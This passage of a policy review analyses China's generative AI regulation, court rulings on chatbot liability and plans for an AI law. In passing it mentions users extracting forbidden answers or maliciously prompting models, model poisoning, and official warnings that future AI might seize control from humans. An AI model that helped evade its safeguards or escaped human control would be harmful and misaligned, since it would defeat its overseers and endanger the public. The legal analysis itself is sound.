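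It is less clear how strict that responsibility is. Chinese regulators call a platform's duties *zhuti zeren*, which Zou and Lu Zhang translate as "principal obligations". The phrase first described the responsibilities of Communist Party organisations and government departments, and entered the law through a 2014 amendment on workplace safety. One scholar they cite takes it to mean that a platform is ultimately responsible for any unlawful activity on it. Others call it a form of strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it was careful. Zou and Lu Zhang think the ambiguity makes the rules harder to enforce and to follow.

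Zou and Lu Zhang cite two Chinese scholars, Yao and Li, who argue that the double set of duties is too heavy and will hold back the industry. Another scholar, Xu, points out that earlier rules kept the duties of producers and technical services separate. Zou and Lu Zhang reply that the technology has combined the two roles, because a chatbot company trains and fine-tunes the model that writes the answer, whereas a social network doesn't write its users' posts.

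This is a good reason to treat the company differently from a social network, but not to make it responsible for everything. Even if a company is careful, a determined user can get a forbidden answer out of its model. Zou and Lu Zhang accept this, and note that Article 4 places general duties on users without making them directly liable. They later propose safe harbours that would exempt companies from liability in certain circumstances.

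The reply also doesn't identify which company is the producer. If our chatbot runs on another firm's model through a programming interface, Article 22 makes both firms service providers. Sun and Zeng expected the company that faces the public to use contracts to shift the risk back to the model's developer. Asia Society worried about the opposite, that a powerful developer would shift its responsibilities onto smaller customers. The Interim Measures don't specify which firm should bear the cost.

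Another scholar, Tang, argues that existing regulations were enough for the content risks of generative AI. Zou and Lu Zhang reply that large language models had greatly increased those risks since ChatGPT, beyond anything anticipated in the Deep Synthesis Regulations. They are probably right about the scale of the risk, but their own analysis gives Tang some support. The Deep Synthesis Regulations already covered chatbots and required content review, and Zou and Lu Zhang find little new institutional design in the Interim Measures. They cite a commentator who identifies only two new elements, the content producer duties and the specific requirements for training data. The case for a new instrument therefore depends largely on those two elements.

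### Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that China is lenient

A critic could accept all of this and still doubt that the rules do much for the public. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China controls information strictly but is strategically lenient towards AI companies in other respects.

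Her argument starts from the American scholar Richard McAdams's theory that law can influence people without punishing them, by informing them and helping them coordinate. She thinks this matters especially in China, where regulators and courts have wide discretion and pay close attention to what the leadership wants. A company therefore reads a new rule partly as a sign of how officials will use that discretion. A rule is a more credible sign than a speech because several departments had to agree on its text.

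Her examples include both lenient and strict regulation. A draft e-commerce law published in 2017 had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Technology companies lobbied against the provisions, most of them were dropped, and investors took the lenient final law as encouragement. In November 2020, financial regulators published strict draft rules on online lending. The next day, the share offering by Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company, was suspended. Draft antitrust guidelines followed about a week later, and regulators in many other fields then joined a crackdown that wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of China's technology companies.

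By mid-2023 China's economy was weak and the government wanted investors back. Angela Huyue Zhang reads the softer July text as a signal that officials who favoured AI development had prevailed over those who wanted strict control. She also thinks the government, as an investor, a customer and a supplier of data, has too large a stake in AI to regulate it harshly. American restrictions on chip exports make the government even less willing to slow Chinese companies down.

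She concludes that the Interim Measures offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public. They mostly repeat existing law and tend to leave disputed questions open. For example, they forbid companies to infringe intellectual property in training data but don't define infringement. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals. She worries that regulators will react too late to a serious accident, because they won't act firmly until the danger is obvious.

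Much of this is compatible with Zou and Lu Zhang's account. Both articles describe the July text as a move towards development, and both describe strict control over information. They differ on the vague duties covering matters such as privacy, intellectual property and discrimination. Zou and Lu Zhang treat these duties as unfinished law, which standards and perhaps a national statute will complete. Angela Huyue Zhang reads the vagueness as a signal to companies that regulators will go easy on them.

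They also seem to disagree about how heavy the burden on companies is, mostly because they look at different duties. Angela Huyue Zhang says the final text moved from strict compliance towards a negligence standard, under which taking proper care is enough. The articles she cites cover accuracy and the quality of training data. Article 4's ban on illegal content has no such qualification, and Article 9 makes the company the producer of that content. A careful company could probably be excused if its chatbot got a date wrong, but it would have much less protection if the chatbot called for Taiwanese independence.

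Her phrase about protective value also needs qualifying, because the Personal Information Protection Law applies to chatbots too. The public therefore has some protection even if the Interim Measures add little. How much such laws protect anyone depends on whether regulators enforce them.

The early enforcement evidence is mainly about information. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that by February 2023 the authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group from integrating ChatGPT into their platforms. Apple then removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, on official orders, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. These actions would be expected under either account, so they don't help much in choosing between the two. Asia Society found that the number of registered generative algorithms had grown more than tenfold since April 2023, and that 16 of them were large language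 models from Chinese companies. These filings don't help much either, because they don't show that anyone was checking how the companies treated their users.

A better test would be whether regulators punish a company for training on personal data without consent, or for a chatbot that discriminates. Zou and Lu Zhang describe no such case because they study the texts of the rules. Asia Society notes that companies can use their own compliance staff, rather than an outside body, to check their systems for discrimination, which fits Angela Huyue Zhang's account.

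According to Asia Society, however, regulators first enforced China's privacy law against a group of major apps and tightened enforcement gradually, partly to avoid crushing smaller companies. If they do the same with AI, the leniency of 2023 will have been an early stage of regulation, which would fit Zou and Lu Zhang's account of trial rules. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote within a year of the Interim Measures taking effect, too early to know whether enforcement would tighten.

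## The changes they proposed in 2025 and what has happened since

Zou and Zhang thought the Interim Measures left a lot unsettled, and they ended their article with proposals for later rules and for a general AI law. China still doesn't have a general AI law, but its courts have dealt with several of the gaps, sometimes with reasoning that conflicts with the article's.

### Suing a chatbot company

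The Interim Measures mostly set out companies' duties to the state. Regulators can warn a company or order it to change something, but the Measures have no rules for people who want to sue a company. Zou and Zhang thought the Civil Code could only partly fill this gap, because Chinese law had no provisions on how to assess damage from AI or on who must prove what. Proof is difficult because outsiders can't easily see why a model gave a particular answer. Zou and Zhang wanted targeted rules on these points, possibly in a general AI law.

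The Guangzhou Internet Court held a generative AI company liable for copyright infringement on 8 February 2024, according to Linklaters' *China*. The claimant held the exclusive Chinese licence for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero series. The article, accepted eight months after the ruling, doesn't discuss the case.

A later case in Hangzhou arose after a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions in early 2025 and got wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot replied that it was right and that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400).

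Liang lost his case in December 2025. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain the ruling in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that an AI can't itself make a binding promise, and that this chatbot hadn't expressed the company's intentions. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so strict product liability didn't apply and the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and used common industry techniques to reduce them. The court emphasised that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

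The ruling clarifies one of the vague duties that Zou and Zhang had criticised. The court read the accuracy requirement in Article 4 of the Interim Measures as a duty to take care, not a guarantee of correct answers. It expected stricter review of illegal and harmful content, and higher technical standards for services such as health care and emotional companionship. Its concern that strict liability would hinder innovation fits Angela Huyue Zhang's view that China is lenient towards AI companies. But People's Court Daily (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, mentions another case in which a court held a company liable after its AI made up a criminal offence.

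On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions, 24 articles of national guidance for judges. In *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court explained that it had worked from existing statutes because China had no dedicated AI law. Under the Opinions, liability requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise.

The Opinions also divide the burden of proof in copyright cases, as China Youth Daily (2026) reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. The copyright owner must give initial evidence that the AI produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, because nobody else can get it. This is close to what Zou and Zhang wanted, but it is a rule for copyright, so someone in Liang's position would probably still have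 to prove that the company was careless.

The court left open whether AI output can have copyright and how to treat companies that train models on other people's work without permission, because opinions on these two major questions differed too much during drafting.

### A safe harbour from the courts

Zou and Zhang wanted companies to remain responsible as content producers but be exempt from liability in certain circumstances. They pointed to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects an internet provider from liability for its users' copyright infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes the material after a valid notice.

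The Opinions apply a similar rule to chatbots that damage someone's reputation or invade their privacy. If a chatbot falsely says that a teacher has a criminal record and she notifies the company, the company must promptly take steps such as stopping the model from repeating the claim. If it doesn't, it is liable for the harm. *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026) describes this as applying the Civil Code's existing safe harbour for online services.

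Zou and Zhang got part of what they asked for, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile with their own. They had defended the content producer rule by arguing that a chatbot company helps create the content by training the model. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters of the Opinions thought that infringement by generative AI was very similar to older kinds of online infringement.

The comparison with a social network is a bit generous to chatbot companies. The teacher can find a public post and report it, but she may never learn what a chatbot tells strangers in private. Deleting a post is also much easier than making sure a model never repeats a claim in different words.

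The safe harbour has other limits. It covers only civil claims, so the CAC can still act against a company whose chatbot produces illegal political content. It also doesn't protect every company that calls itself a neutral platform. In another Ultraman case, described by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a platform argued that it had only integrated open-source models and that its users had supplied the training pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court still found it liable for contributory infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200).

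### Developers, app makers and users

The Interim Measures give foundation model developers and app makers the same duties, so Zou and Zhang proposed tiered duties instead. Developers would have more room to experiment, while app makers would face closer scrutiny, softened by safe harbours.

The Opinions let judges separate the two case by case. In copyright disputes, judges consider how much control each party had, who supplied the training data, what precautions each took and who profited. This is fairer than giving both identical duties, but it gives companies little certainty before a dispute. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, still listed dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users as work for future legislation.

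Zou and Zhang's tiers make sense for content risks but less sense for risks that come from the model itself. An app maker knows its users and can filter what they see, but it usually can't inspect the training data of a model it rents or remove a dangerous ability from it. Every app built on that model may have the same problem. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models for roughly this reason.

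They also thought the Measures put too little responsibility on users, and suggested that a user's responsibility should depend on how much the user contributed and what the output was for. The Opinions move in this direction. A user who maliciously prompts a model into producing infringing content is liable for the harm, and the company can become liable too if it ignores a notice. A user also infringes copyright by using AI to make something substantially similar to an earlier work they knew or should have known about, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

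Users who lose access to a service have gained less from the debate. Zou and Zhang warned that without a right of appeal, companies might cut people off arbitrarily. The appeal channel in the Deep Synthesis Regulations may not help much, because the company that imposed the ban runs it. If a company risks punishment for illegal content but risks little by banning an innocent user, it has a reason to ban too many people. An independent appeal body could help, but Zou and Zhang don't propose one.

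### Algorithm filing and labels

Zou and Zhang also complained that nobody had explained the legal effect of algorithm filing. It could be a condition that companies must meet in advance, or it could help decide who is liable after something goes wrong. They wanted a general AI law to settle this.

In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court counted the company's completed filings and security assessments as evidence of reasonable care, so filing can help a company defend itself afterwards. The court also relied on the warnings to users and on evidence of several layers of technical safeguards, which is reassuring because a company can submit accurate paperwork about a bad system. Zhi wants filing and security assessment moved from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, so their legal basis was still weak in mid-2026.

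Labelling regulation has followed Zou and Zhang's expectations much more closely. The CAC published the final labelling rules on 14 March 2025, and they took effect that September, two years after the voluntary guidelines. They keep the conspicuous and hidden labels from the Deep Synthesis Regulations and add requirements that platforms check for signs of AI-generated content and that users declare it when they post it.

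Kramer (2026), in *Tackling regulatory gaps in AI*, a student blog from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes the labelling requirement as covering all AI content. The rules on conspicuous labels are narrower. They refer to the list in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Regulations, so they keep the broad wording about confusing the public that Zou and Zhang had criticised. If a user asks, a company can also provide a file without a conspicuous label, as long as it has explained the user's labelling duties and keeps a record for at least six months.

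### The general AI law

When Zou and Zhang wrote, China appeared to be working on a general AI law like the EU's. They expected it to take a few years, and wanted it to combine the scattered rules and define who is liable for what. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already published a model law in August 2023.

The prediction looked wrong for a while. Kramer reports that China effectively dropped the plan from its 2025 agenda. In October 2025 the legislature instead added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. Caixin Global, in *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), interpreted this as a strategic shift away from a single law, which had stalled.

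Plans for a comprehensive AI law returned in 2026. In its legislative plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The national legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day in May, which asks the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation but sets no date for any review. Caixin reported that on 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up a "foundational" and comprehensive law. It also noted that China still had no national AI statute.

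Zou and Zhang's expectation could therefore still be met, but it is hard to say when the law will come or how closely it will resemble the AI Act. Zhi argues that China should regulate separate fields first and pass a unified law when conditions allow. He also wants the legislation to give prominence to innovation. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside him, wants it to focus on a framework that sets out who decides what. Such a law could be quite short and leave most of the detail to regulators.

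The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, does little of what Zou and Zhang proposed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms and infrastructure. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* also lists ethical oversight and risk monitoring. Article 20 mainly gives tasks to the state and doesn't divide liability between companies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the amendment also increased fines, but for breaches of cybersecurity duties in general.

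Meanwhile, China has continued to draft rules on single subjects. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI companions, which are services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The State Council's plan also calls for separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so a general law probably wouldn't end the vertical approach.

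### Europe and America since the article

Zou and Zhang compared China's missing liability rules with the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case. That contrast became outdated in February 2025, a month after the article appeared, when the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and eases the burden of proof in some cases. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, refused to treat a chatbot as a product.

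The EU's public enforcement has become stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The highest fine under China's amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*. But Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, so fines are a poor measure of their power.

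The American comparison is also out of date. The article cites President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of labelling policy, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the month the article was published. The article doesn't compare China with the UK, where Zou had advised the government on AI.

### Risks outside the article

The article covers false and illegal content, privacy, data security, intellectual property and discrimination, but barely discusses AI that helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control.

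Chinese officials do discuss these dangers. Zou and Zhang quote TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 on information and content, but it also warns that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and that future systems might try to seize control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. People's Court Daily quotes a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in which Xi Jinping called for timely improvements in measures against loss of control.

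Readers of the article alone could therefore underestimate official interest in extreme risks. But the framework isn't binding, and the rules Zou and Zhang study were mostly about information, so their emphasis fairly reflects the law at the time. The Interim Measures would also be poorly suited to controlling a dangerous model, because they exempt research and internal use.

### What other countries could borrow

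Zou and Zhang agree with Matt Sheehan that democracies can learn from China's rules despite their different political systems. They think other countries could use algorithm disclosure, content labels, technical standards and quick rules for particular technologies, but that the Chinese model may be hard to adapt to places where information flows more freely.

That limit matters more for some tools than for others. A label in a picture's metadata can serve much the same purpose in Paris as in Beijing. But the effect of a duty to stop a chatbot from producing "harmful" information depends on who decides what is harmful and whether anyone can challenge the decision. Algorithm filing is somewhere in between, since a regulator could use the same information to check for discrimination or to control what people read.

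China is also trying to spread its approach through international bodies. Its market regulator says China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, including 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. The figures are the regulator's own, reported by a state news agency, and other countries may not use the standards China has led. In November 2026, China's legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

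Zou and Zhang wanted international cooperation partly because they feared a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete to have the most lenient rules. Some later events fit that fear, though there isn't yet a general race. Besides withdrawing the liability proposal, the EU has proposed major amendments to the AI Act and its data protection law, which Mondaq expects to relax the rules on data considerably. The Hangzhou court gave innovation as a reason for rejecting strict liability. But in the same period, China made labels compulsory and the Commission gained its power to fine model developers.
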